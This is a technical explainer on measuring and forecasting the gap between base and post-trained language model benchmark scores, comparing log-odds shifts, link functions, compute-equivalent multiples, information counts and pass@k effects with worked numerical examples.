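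A forecast is less sensitive to the assumed ceiling than the log-odds shift δ is if the checkpoint scores about as well as the finished model's base version did. Suppose post-training raised the finished model's score from 60% to 85%. Applying the same shift to a checkpoint at 70% gives a forecast of 90% with a ceiling of 100%, and 87% with a ceiling of 90%. For a checkpoint at 20%, the same two ceilings give 49% and 64%. A wrong ceiling causes the largest errors when someone measures a gap near the top of a test and applies it near the bottom.

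### Shifts on items and shifts on averages

The Rasch model describes individual items, but developers usually have only a benchmark average, and the logit of an average is not the average of the logits. Suppose the base model has a 90% chance on half the items and a 10% chance on the other half, for a mean of 50%. If post-training adds 1.0 to the log-odds of every item, the easy items rise to 96.1% and the hard ones to 23.2%, for a mean of 59.6%. The log-odds of the mean therefore rise from 0 to only 0.39, although those of every item rose by 1.0.

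The benchmark shift is smaller because items close to 0 or 100% move little in percentage points, and the mean is an average of percentages. If every item had started at 50%, the mean would have risen to 73.1% and the benchmark shift would have been the full 1.0. Statisticians call this mismatch between item-level and benchmark-level shifts noncollapsibility, and the odds ratios in Colnet and colleagues' example showed it too. *Making apples from oranges* explains that it appears even in an ideal randomised trial of any size, so it isn't a sampling error or a sign of an unfair comparison. Both shifts are correct, but they are different quantities.

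A constant discount would be easy to handle, but the discount changes with the base score. These are the results on the same benchmark for weaker checkpoints, with a shift of exactly 1.0 on every item each time:

| Base mean | Post-trained mean | Benchmark-level shift |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | 15.7% | 0.88 |
| 28.2% | 40.4% | 0.54 |
| 50.0% | 59.6% | 0.39 |

The gap on each item is constant, but someone looking only at the averages would conclude that post-training helps stronger checkpoints less. Applying the weakest checkpoint's shift of 0.88 to the checkpoint at 50% would give a forecast of 71%, which is 11 points too high.

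This benchmark is an extreme case because it has no items of medium difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* log-odds, the benchmark shift is approximately the item shift divided by √(1 + 0.35*s*²). In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) estimated *s* at 1.21 for a set of school-level word problems, which would reduce an item shift of 1.0 to a benchmark shift of about 0.8. A wide spread of difficulty also flattens the curve for the whole benchmark, which is why Ho and colleagues interpret their slope α_b as a measure of how varied a benchmark's tasks are.

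If both models have answered the same questions, the item-level shift can be estimated from the items that only one of them solved. Under the Rasch model with a fixed gain δ, the odds that the post-trained model is the one that solved such an item are *e*^δ, whatever the item's difficulty. The estimate of δ is therefore the natural logarithm of the number of items that only the post-trained model solved divided by the number that only the base model solved. In the 500-question example, those numbers are 135 and 10, so the estimate is ln(13.5), or 2.60, with a standard error of √(1/135 + 1/10), or 0.33. The benchmark-level shift from the same answers was 1.19. The item-level estimate assumes that each answer is an independent draw and that the shift is the same on every item.

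To forecast a benchmark average from an item-level shift, the developer has to go back through the items. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, write the benchmark score as the mean of the item curves:

score = (1/*N*) Σⱼ σ( *d*ⱼ(θ − *z*ⱼ) )

where *d*ⱼ and *z*ⱼ are the discrimination and difficulty of item *j*. The developer would estimate the checkpoint's θ, add the gain in ability measured on a finished model, and average the predicted success rates. On the imaginary benchmark this procedure gives the correct 59.6%. The more common method fits a single S-shaped curve to the benchmark average, and its parameters don't transfer to another benchmark.

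Item-level fitting needs more data. Truong and colleagues used 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks, but once they had estimated the item parameters, 50 questions per benchmark were enough to place a new model. They also used the probability a model gave to the correct option, which carries more information than whether its answer was right or wrong. Ho and colleagues used benchmark averages because item-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. Their capability scale is therefore in benchmark-level logits, so a Δ*C* from it should not be mixed with a Δθ from an item-level fit.

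### Saturation survives the conversion

The logit stretches the distances between high scores, but this corrects for a ceiling only if the true ceiling is 100% and the test still separates strong models. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* shows what can happen when these conditions don't hold. The benchmark has 100 problem templates in 15 languages, with 20 variants of each. The researchers tested 46 configurations of instruction-tuned models and used a logistic model with separate terms for languages, templates and models.

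Models did better in languages with more text on the web, and this advantage shrank as models grew (the interaction coefficient was −0.265, in log-odds per standard deviation of each variable). But a quarter of the model-language combinations scored above 90%, so large models might have had little room left to improve in English while still improving in Marathi. With reasoning mode on, the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 scored 97.5% and 98.0% in English, a difference of 0.23 in log-odds, and 66.2% and 90.2% in Marathi, a difference of 1.55.

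Enevoldsen and colleagues refitted the model after removing saturated results. Dropping individual cells above 90% changed the interaction from −0.265 to −0.245, but selecting cells by their own outcome introduces bias. Dropping whole models that reached 95% in English gave −0.205, and dropping those that reached 90% gave −0.188. They concluded that the ceiling had produced roughly a quarter to a third of the original estimate and that the rest was real. The last fit used only 20 of the 46 configurations, so part of the change may come from the different mix of models.

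The same study measured a gap that more closely resembles elicitation. Turning on a model's reasoning mode raised the log-odds by 0.67 for a model of average size, but this gain shrank by 0.34 for each standard deviation increase in model size (about 3.6 times as many parameters). On this evidence, the gap was not constant in log-odds. It is unclear how much of the decline the ceiling caused, because only three models run both with and without reasoning remained after the strictest filter.

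The study also found that models scored 3.1 points lower on the newly generated variants than on the original questions, and that the correlation between this loss and the model's accuracy was −0.02. A correlation near zero could come from a gap that is steady in percentage points, but it could also come from a constant log-odds shift, which produces small losses at both ends of the accuracy range and large losses in the middle.

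### Other link functions

The logistic curve is one of several link functions, which turn an unbounded ability into a success rate. Another, the probit, uses the cumulative normal distribution, Φ. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) describes its properties as very similar to those of the logit, and both are symmetric, meaning they treat successes and failures alike. The complementary log-log link, ln(−ln(1−*p*)), is asymmetric. Its curve leaves zero gradually and approaches one quickly, according to *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026). The log-log link does the reverse. The Cauchit is symmetric but has much heavier tails than the logit.

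The table compares the links on two gaps to show where their results differ. The first column applies METR's gap (5% to 30%) to a checkpoint at 20%. The second applies another gap (35% to 50%) to a checkpoint at 45%.

| Link | 5% to 30%, applied at 20% | 35% to 50%, applied at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-log | 52% | 59% |
| Probit | 61% | 60% |
| Logit | 67% | 60% |
| Complementary log-log | 79% | 62% |
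| Cauchit | 93% | 61% |

In the middle of the scale, the choice changes the forecast by at most 3 points. When the base score is near the floor, the forecasts range from 52% to 93%, a wider spread than between percentage points and log-odds. Even the logit and the probit, which are hard to tell apart in most data, give forecasts 6 points apart. Their order reverses for a checkpoint weaker than the one that supplied the gap. At a base score of 1%, METR's gap gives a forecast of 8% with the logit and 11% with the probit.

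An asymmetric link is sometimes preferable. *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions* (2026) notes that such links often fit better when one outcome is much more common than the other, as on a benchmark that nearly every model fails. The complementary log-log link suits a task that a model can solve in any one of several independent ways, and the log-log link suits a task in which several steps must all succeed.

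Published benchmark scores provide little evidence for choosing between log-odds and percentage points. Ho and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 1,324 scores from models across a wide range of ability, then refitted the data with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%. On any one benchmark, the logistic curve treats equal gains in capability as equal gains in log-odds, while the straight line treats them as equal gains in percentage points. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variance and the straight line 86.8%, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well.

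## Compute-equivalent multiples and other units of input

Percentage points, ratios and log-odds describe a gap by its effect on the score. A gap can also be described by how much more of some input, usually pre-training compute, would have produced the same improvement. This approach gave no forecast for METR's gap, because METR named two models and had no reference curve. With a curve the calculation is short, but the answer depends heavily on the curve's slope and shape.

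### Measuring a gap in compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, named this unit the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). They wanted to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks, where a gain of five points can mean very different things. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute *C* and measure its score without the technique.
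2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute *C*, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training compute at which a model without the technique would reach the score from step 2.
4. Divide the two: CEG = *C*′/*C*.

The extra compute in step 3 goes to more pre-training of the same kind, with no special data for the task. The models should also be compute-optimal, meaning the developer has divided the compute between model size and amount of data in the way that gives the best result.

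Step 3 is the difficult one. If a larger plain model already exists, a direct comparison gives a bound. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20. If no such model exists, the analyst fits a curve *f* from compute to score, using plain models of at least three sizes, and calculates *f*⁻¹(enhanced score)/*C*.

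Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they reviewed had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, and that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. They relied on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single figure.

Many of these techniques are prompts or tools. InstructGPT is the closest example of a full gap between a base model and a post-trained one. OpenAI made it from GPT-3 by instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on human preferences. Its compute-equivalent gain was above 3,900 when human raters judged how well it followed instructions and above 130 on some language benchmarks, but many other benchmarks showed no gain. The highest figure overstates the method's benefit because the reinforcement learning had trained the model to please raters. Even excluding that figure, the same post-training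 process gave very different multiples on different tests.

### Extra compute and saved compute

The four steps measure how much extra compute the plain model needs to match the enhanced model. Davidson and colleagues note that it is equally valid to measure how much the developer could shrink the enhanced model's training run and still match the plain model.

Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute raises log-odds by 0.8 for base models and by 1.0 for post-trained models, and that post-training adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a model with compute *C*. The base model then needs 10^(0.5/0.8), or 4.2, times as much compute to match the post-trained model. The post-trained model can match the base model with its compute divided by 10^(0.5/1.0), or 3.2. The multiple for the same gap is therefore 4.2 or 3.2, depending on which model's compute is varied.

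The saving is smaller because the post-trained model that matches the original base model has 3.2 times less compute, and post-training adds only 0.4 at that size. If both slopes were 0.8, both definitions would give 4.2. The two definitions agree at every size only if the gain does not vary with scale.

A developer forecasting a post-trained score needs the first definition, because the checkpoint's compute is already known and the score is the unknown.

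### The link to log-odds

Suppose the base models' log-odds, corrected for floor and ceiling, rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and post-training adds a shift δ:

base: logit(*p*) = *a* + β log₁₀ *C*

post-trained: logit(*p*) = *a* + β log₁₀ *C* + δ

Here β is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. A base model with compute *C*′ matches the post-trained one when *a* + β log₁₀ *C*′ = *a* + β log₁₀ *C* + δ. Subtracting and dividing by β gives log₁₀(*C*′/*C*) = δ/β, so

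CEG = 10^(δ/β)

The table applies this to a shift of 0.5, which would raise a score from 20% to 29%, and to METR's shift of 2.1. The values of β are invented.

| β | Base score of 20% after tenfold compute | CEG for δ = 0.5 | CEG for δ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 53% | 2.2 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 4.2 | 420 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 316 | 30 billion |

On one benchmark with a reference curve like this, β is the same for every model, so the compute multiple is steady whenever δ is steady. The two scales also give the same forecast. For METR's checkpoint at 20%, the developer multiplies the compute by 10^(δ/β) and reads the new score off the curve. This raises the log-odds by β × δ/β = δ, so the forecast is 67% whatever the value of β.

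The forecast depends on the shape of the reference curve. If base scores rose by a fixed number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, a fixed multiple of compute would be worth a fixed number of points, and the forecast would be 45%. The compute multiple therefore gives the same forecast as whichever of the other two scales makes the reference curve a straight line. It gives a different forecast only if the curve is straight on neither scale.

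If log-odds rise by 0.8 per tenfold increase in compute below a score of 50% and by 0.4 above it, a shift of 0.5 in log-odds is equivalent to 4.2 times the compute for a weak model and 18 times for a strong one. A gap that stayed constant in log-odds would therefore appear to grow when expressed as a multiple of compute.

The shift δ and the compute multiple can both stay constant across benchmarks only if the benchmarks have the same β. If β is 0.8 on one benchmark and 1.5 on another, a δ of 0.5 on both corresponds to multiples of 4.2 and 2.2, respectively. For the multiple to be 4.2 on both, δ would have to be 0.5 on the first and 0.94 on the second.

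The multiple should arguably vary less between benchmarks than the gap in log-odds. In Ho and colleagues' equation, a gain in capability shifts the log-odds on benchmark *b* by the benchmark's slope α_b times the gain. Let tenfold compute add κ to capability, which is an extra assumption that their equation does not need, and let post-training add Δ. Tenfold compute then raises the log-odds by β = α_bκ, and post-training raises them by δ = α_bΔ. The slope cancels in the ratio, so δ/β = Δ/κ on every benchmark, and the developer could carry the multiple from one test to another without converting it.

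This works only if pre-training and post-training improve the same single capability. InstructGPT's uneven results are a reason to doubt that they do.

### Reference curves that are flat or too short

Google made the Minerva models by fine-tuning its PaLM language models on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text. Davidson and colleagues estimated Minerva's CEG on four tests, assuming that PaLM's scores rise by a fixed number of points with each tenfold increase in compute. They repeated the estimate with majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer.

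| Test | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |

The estimates range from 5 to 1,200,000. Davidson and colleagues found some of them implausibly high and concluded that the assumed curve did not describe the true scaling well.

The compute multiple becomes very large when the reference curve is shallow, because its exponent is the gap divided by the slope. If base models gain 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 24-point gap takes six tenfold increases, a multiple of one million. If they gain 5 points, the multiple is about 63,000, so a one-point difference in slope changes the multiple about 16-fold. A high CEG may therefore reflect how little extra pre-training improves the test score rather than how much post-training does.

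The highest estimates also lie far outside the data. The largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, used about 67 times the training compute of the smallest, with 8 billion. Even counted from the smallest model, a multiple of 1,200,000 describes a base model with about 18,000 times the compute of the largest PaLM, and nobody knows how such a model would score. On the harder tests, the comparison supports only a lower bound, and Davidson and colleagues report that fine-tuning alone was worth more than 67 times the training compute. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, it supports an upper bound of 9, because the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the largest PaLM, which had used 9 times as much compute.

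Within the range of the data, the analyst can at least calculate the uncertainty. If the errors in δ and β are independent,

SE(log₁₀ CEG) ≈ (δ/β) × √[ (SE(δ)/δ)² + (SE(β)/β)² ]

The earlier model that went from 20% to 45% had a δ of 1.19 with a standard error of 0.11. If β is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1, the CEG is 31, with a 95% interval from 11 to 87. The interval is this wide even though the analyst knows the gap to within a few percentage points.

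The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is meaningless when the fitted curve slopes downwards. Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, from models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. Without the prompt, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one on Aqua, a set of algebra problems, so the fitted line fell as models grew. The resulting CEG was 0.05, equivalent to a 95% cut in training compute, even though the prompt raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

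On the other seven benchmarks in that comparison, the estimates were between 1.2 and 2. Davidson and colleagues' main estimate for the same technique, which used PaLM, was above 9 on many benchmarks. They give two reasons for the difference. The PaLM comparison had more mathematical and symbolic tasks, which benefit most from written reasoning. The largest PaLM model was also trained on too little data for its size, so it scored lower than its compute should have allowed, which made the reference curve too shallow and the multiple too high.

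No compute-equivalent multiple exists for a task that base models cannot do at any size. More pre-training will not let a model without tools browse the web, so the gap between it and an agent with a browser cannot be expressed as a multiple of compute. METR avoided this problem by running the GPT-4 base model inside the same program as the later releases. But this doesn't help if every base model still scores zero, because the curve of score against compute is then flat.

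The formula *f*⁻¹(enhanced score)/*C* also assumes that the base model lies exactly on the reference curve, a weakness that matters for forecasts. Suppose β is 0.8, post-training adds 0.5, and the base model was already 0.2 above the curve because its developer had unusually good data. The formula then gives 10^(0.7/0.8), or 7.5, although the multiple for post-training alone is 4.2. Dividing by the compute at which the curve reaches the base score, instead of by *C*, removes this error.

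The same correction suits unfinished checkpoints. A developer chooses a model's size for the whole run, so partway through training the model is too large to be compute-optimal for the data it has seen. Its actual compute therefore overstates its position on the curve, and its score is a better guide to that position.

### Multiples that change with scale

The best controlled evidence on whether a compute multiple stays constant comes from changes to pre-training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the CEG as a function of compute. It uses the saved-compute definition, in which *f*(*C*) is the factor by which a better training method can cut a budget of *C* and still match the older method.

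Researchers trained small language models of two designs: the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, and the Transformer, which replaced it. They compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after subtracting the part they estimated no model could remove. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

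Both figures are correct for the same pair of designs. On a graph with logarithmic axes, each design's loss falls in a roughly straight line as compute grows, and the horizontal distance between the lines gives the multiple. These two lines spread apart, so the multiple grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern Transformer with one in which they had undone four later refinements. Those lines were nearly parallel, so that multiple hardly changed with scale. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so any figure for today's models is an extrapolation.

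Post-training could behave either way. Davidson and colleagues observe that larger models often benefit more from the techniques they studied, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. If gains usually grow with scale, a multiple measured on a large finished model will be too high for an earlier checkpoint. In Enevoldsen and colleagues' results, however, the log-odds gain from reasoning mode shrank as models grew.

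Multiples from separate improvements are also hard to combine. If one change is worth 2 times the compute and another 3 times, the obvious estimate for both together is 6 times. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by measuring their improvements one at a time and then together. The product of the separate gains was 21.7 times the compute of the LSTM baseline, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. (The match with the earlier 7.9 is a coincidence.) On a logarithmic scale, the measured gain was about two-thirds of the predicted gain.

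The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT is the product of two such multiples. Fine-tuning improved performance over prompting alone by more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and reinforcement learning improved it over fine-tuning by more than a further 130-fold increase did. The first factor is measured along the curve for prompted models and the second along the curve for fine-tuned models, so multiplying them is valid only if the two curves are parallel. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combining techniques brings diminishing returns. A developer who needs the gap for a whole post-training process should measure it from start to finish rather than multiply the factors for each stage.

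### Keeping the reference curve up to date

Better data, designs and training methods let newer models reach a given score with less compute, so a reference curve goes out of date. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year, although their own experiments account for far less of this gain at small scales. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate from benchmark scores at about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

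If training recipes become six times as compute-efficient each year, a base model trained with this year's recipe scores as well as a model trained with six times its compute on last year's recipe. An analyst who uses last year's curve of score against compute to convert the post-trained model's score to compute, then divides by the model's actual compute, will overstate the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) sixfold. Converting both the base and post-trained scores with the same curve, and comparing the results, removes the error if the new recipe improves compute efficiency by the same factor at every scale. It does not remove the error if the recipe also changes the curve's slope, as the move from LSTMs to Transformers did.

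The choice of baseline can determine whether efficiency appears to improve. Suppose developers train larger models each year without changing the Transformer recipe. Efficiency would appear to rise every year relative to the LSTM, because the Transformer's multiple over the LSTM grows with compute, but it would stay flat relative to the Transformer itself.

A compute multiple is meaningful only alongside the date and training recipe of its reference models. The same is true of company safety rules that use "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for gains in efficiency.

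### Post-training data needed to reach a score

The compute multiple refers to pre-training that nobody carried out. One can instead count the data that post-training actually uses. *No Second Run* fits a straight line to a model's score as fine-tuning proceeds:

score after *N* steps = *b* + *k* log₁₀(*N*/*N*₀)

*N*₀ is the first step at which the researchers test the model, *b* is the fitted score at that step, and *k* is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in data. Solving for *N* gives the fine-tuning needed to reach a target score *s*\*:

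*N*\* = *N*₀ × 10^((*s*\* − *b*)/*k*)

As in the CEG formula, the exponent is a difference in scores divided by a slope, so small errors in the slope can have large effects.

The researchers fine-tuned their own base model 801-30B-A3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same data. On BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly, their model scored 31.3% after 55 training steps and Qwen3 scored 40.0%. But their model gained 8.6 points per tenfold increase in steps, compared with 3.3 for Qwen3. By step 697 their model had overtaken Qwen3, and at step 3,485 it led 48.7% to 46.3%.

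Which model needs less data depends on the target. If we take the scores at step 55 as *b*, the formula gives about 2,100 steps for 801-30B-A3B to reach 45% and about 1,700 for Qwen3. For 48%, it gives 4,700 and 13,500. These estimates are rough because progress was not quite linear in log steps. Lines drawn from the first scores would cross near step 2,400, long after the real scores did.

The unit stops being useful on hard tests, much as the compute multiple does. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, Qwen3 had reached 8.8% after 1,922 steps and was gaining 5 points with each tenfold increase in fine-tuning. The other model had reached 43.4%. At its fitted rate, Qwen3 would have needed more than 7 million times as much fine-tuning to match that score. This shows only that Qwen3 would not reach 43.4% with this data.

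As a measure of the gap, the data requirement also ignores whatever the first few dozen tuning steps achieve, because the fit excludes the untuned base model. Those steps may fix many of the answer-format failures that lower base scores. The paper uses the measure to compare different models and leaves its use on checkpoints of a single run to future work.

### Bits of information needed to reach a score

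A thousand training examples may contain a lot of information that a model lacks, or mostly repeat what it already knows. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, therefore count bits. They define the complexity of a task at a target score as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the help of a given model:

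complexity(*s*\*, model) = min { length of *P* : score of *P* using the model ≥ *s*\* }

The program contains everything needed to adapt the model to the task. This can be a prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or a small set of extra trained parameters, along with the code to apply them. Standard software libraries don't count towards its length. No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so each program the researchers found gives only an upper bound on the shortest length.

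Some of these bounds are very low. The unmodified base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, so the last 6 points needed a program 275 times as long. A gap in bits can therefore grow by a large factor while the gap in points or log-odds changes little.

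The study also compared models before and after post-training. The best GSM8K score obtained with the pre-trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model, 67.6%, required a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. By this measure, post-training had already done most of the adaptation, cutting the program length still needed roughly 500-fold.

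That factor is only a rough estimate, because both lengths are upper bounds and the ratio of two upper bounds is not a bound on the true ratio. The developers also included training data for GSM8K in post-training, which probably explains part of the reduction.

*Bits That Count* uses a different count, Donoway and colleagues' measure of absorbed information, which they call the excess description length. If a model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, the answer costs −log₂ *p* bits, so an answer with a probability of one in eight costs 3 bits. For *n* training examples,

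excess description length = Σᵢ (cost of answer *i* just before the model trains on it) − *n* × (average cost of a new answer after training)

Suppose encoding four training answers takes 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits when the model is first given each one, and the trained model needs an average of 1.5 bits per unseen answer. The total is 12 bits. At 1.5 bits each, four answers would still take 6 bits, so the model has absorbed the other 6. Training on random answers gives a figure near zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps with new examples.

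With this measure, *Bits That Count* found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's maximum performance. The pattern held for several model families and for tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning.

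Bits can distinguish two cases that look identical on every score-based scale. Two checkpoints might both rise from 20% to 45%, one after absorbing a few bits and the other after absorbing thousands. The first probably had the ability already, and other forms of elicitation would likely reveal it too. The second checkpoint's gain would depend much more on the particular training data, which is a reason to be cautious about applying its gap to a model with different post-training.

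However, neither count of bits converts a base score into a forecast. The developer has to adapt each checkpoint and measure the score it reaches, whereas the compute multiple needs only the base score and a reference curve. Adaptation doesn't always require training, though. For the shortest programs, Vergara-Browne and colleagues got their best results from prompts.

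## Scores that need several steps or allow several attempts

Many success rates combine simpler ones. One benchmark may count a task as solved only if the model gets every step right, while another may count it as solved if any of several attempts works. The same underlying improvement can therefore produce a large gap on one benchmark and a small gap on another. A developer who knows the scoring rule can often reverse it to recover the simpler rates, and that reversal determines which scale to use.

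### When every step must succeed

Suppose a task has *L* steps, the model completes each one with the same probability *s*, and a single failure ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the success rate for the whole task is *p* = *s*^*L*. The table shows what happens when post-training raises *s* from 0.90 to 0.95.

| Steps | Base | Post-trained | Gap | Log-odds shift | ln *p*₁ / ln *p*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
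| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 25 points | 1.03 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 7 points | 2.78 | 0.49 |

The gap in points rises and then falls as tasks get longer, and the log-odds shift keeps growing. Only the last column stays constant, because ln *p* = *L* ln *s* and the number of steps cancels:

ln *p*₁ / ln *p*₀ = (*L* ln *s*₁) / (*L* ln *s*₀) = ln *s*₁ / ln *s*₀

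Keeping this ratio fixed is the same as using the log-log link. When *s* is close to 1, −ln *s* is close to the failure rate 1 − *s*, so a ratio of 0.49 means that post-training roughly halved the chance of getting a single step wrong.

A checkpoint that completes 80% of steps scores 10.7% on ten-step tasks. Keeping the ratio at 0.49 gives a forecast of 34%, adding the 25 points gives 36%, and adding the task-level log-odds shift of 1.03 gives 25%. A constant log-odds gain on each step doesn't produce a constant log-odds gain on the task, so a forecaster who expects a constant gain should apply it to the step. A shift of 0.75 raises the step success rate from 80% to 89%, which makes the ten-step score 33%.

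The steps don't have to be equally hard, because ln *p* is the sum of the logarithms of the steps' success rates, and the ratio still holds as long as post-training multiplies each logarithm by the same factor. It doesn't hold when post-training helps some steps more than others. Suppose nine steps succeed 99% of the time and the tenth succeeds 40% of the time. Halving the failure rate on the nine easy steps raises the score only from 37% to 38%, and the ratio is 0.95.

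The assumption that steps fail independently matters more. If a model fails only by misreading the instructions, and the misreading ruins every step, the success rate is the same for any number of steps. Models can also notice and fix their mistakes, so one bad step need not ruin the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) first assumes constant step accuracy and no self-correction, then finds in experiments that accuracy changes over a long task and that models may correct themselves.

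Averaging over tasks of different lengths distorts the ratio even when all the assumptions hold. On a benchmark with equal numbers of one-step and fifty-step tasks, raising *s* from 0.90 to 0.95 moves the average from 45% to 51%. The ratio calculated from these averages is 0.84, although it is 0.49 for each kind of task. The developer should therefore group tasks by length before calculating the ratio.

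### When any attempt may succeed

Programming and mathematics benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a single problem, therefore,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

This is the multi-step rule applied to failures. Suppose post-training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 5% to 30%.

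| Attempts | Base | Post-trained | Gap | Log-odds shift | Ratio of log failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 25 points | 2.10 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 10% | 51% | 41 points | 2.27 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 97% | 57 points | 3.94 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 92% | over 99.9% | 8 points | 15.3 | 7.0 |

The last column is ln(1 − post-trained score) / ln(1 − base score), and *k* cancels from it as *L* did before. It corresponds to the complementary log-log link. The 7.0 means that one attempt by the post-trained model gives about the same chance of success as seven by the base model, so this ratio also states the gap as a multiple of an input, here the number of attempts.

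All this applies to a single problem, but a benchmark's pass@k is an average over many, which *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes as 1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*k*], where E denotes the average over problems. Suppose the base model has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, and post-training makes one attempt at a solvable problem worth seven of the base model's. With a single attempt, the benchmark score rises from 5% to 26%, and the ratio of log failure rates is 5.9. With ten attempts, it rises from 33% to 50%, and the ratio is 1.8. The ratio is lower even though the improvement is the same, because with ten attempts the post-trained model solves nearly all the solvable problems.

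A model's chance of success varies widely between real tasks, even those of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks it always failed are out of its reach, ten attempts at each task would solve at most about two-thirds of them, compared with 99.9% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. For 83% of the pairings of a model with a task, repeated attempts all had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent and success depended only on the model and the length of the task.

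When *k* is large, a different scale, the plain error ratio, might be steady. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that failure on each problem can fall exponentially with *k* while the benchmark average follows a power law, provided that enough problems have success rates near zero. The benchmark failure rate is then roughly *A* × *k*^−α. If post-training changes *A* but not the exponent α, *k* cancels from the ratio. But reinforcement learning often changes α, so this condition may not hold.

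### When the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at *k* = 128. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

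Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model more likely to find some solutions it could already find, but leaves it unable to find others. Their histograms of accuracy per problem fit this account. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a success rate of zero.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report scores on 500 competition problems for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, before and after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The last two columns are calculated from their scores.

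| Attempts | Base | Trained | Gap | Ratio of log failure rates | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | +13.0 points | 1.44 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | +0.8 points | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | −2.5 points | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | −3.2 points | 0.81 | 1.84 |

Every scale considered so far preserves the order of the scores, so the gap is a gain at *k* = 1 and a loss at *k* = 256 whichever is used. A gap measured with one number of attempts therefore can't be carried over to another, and anyone quoting a gap in pass@k should state *k*.

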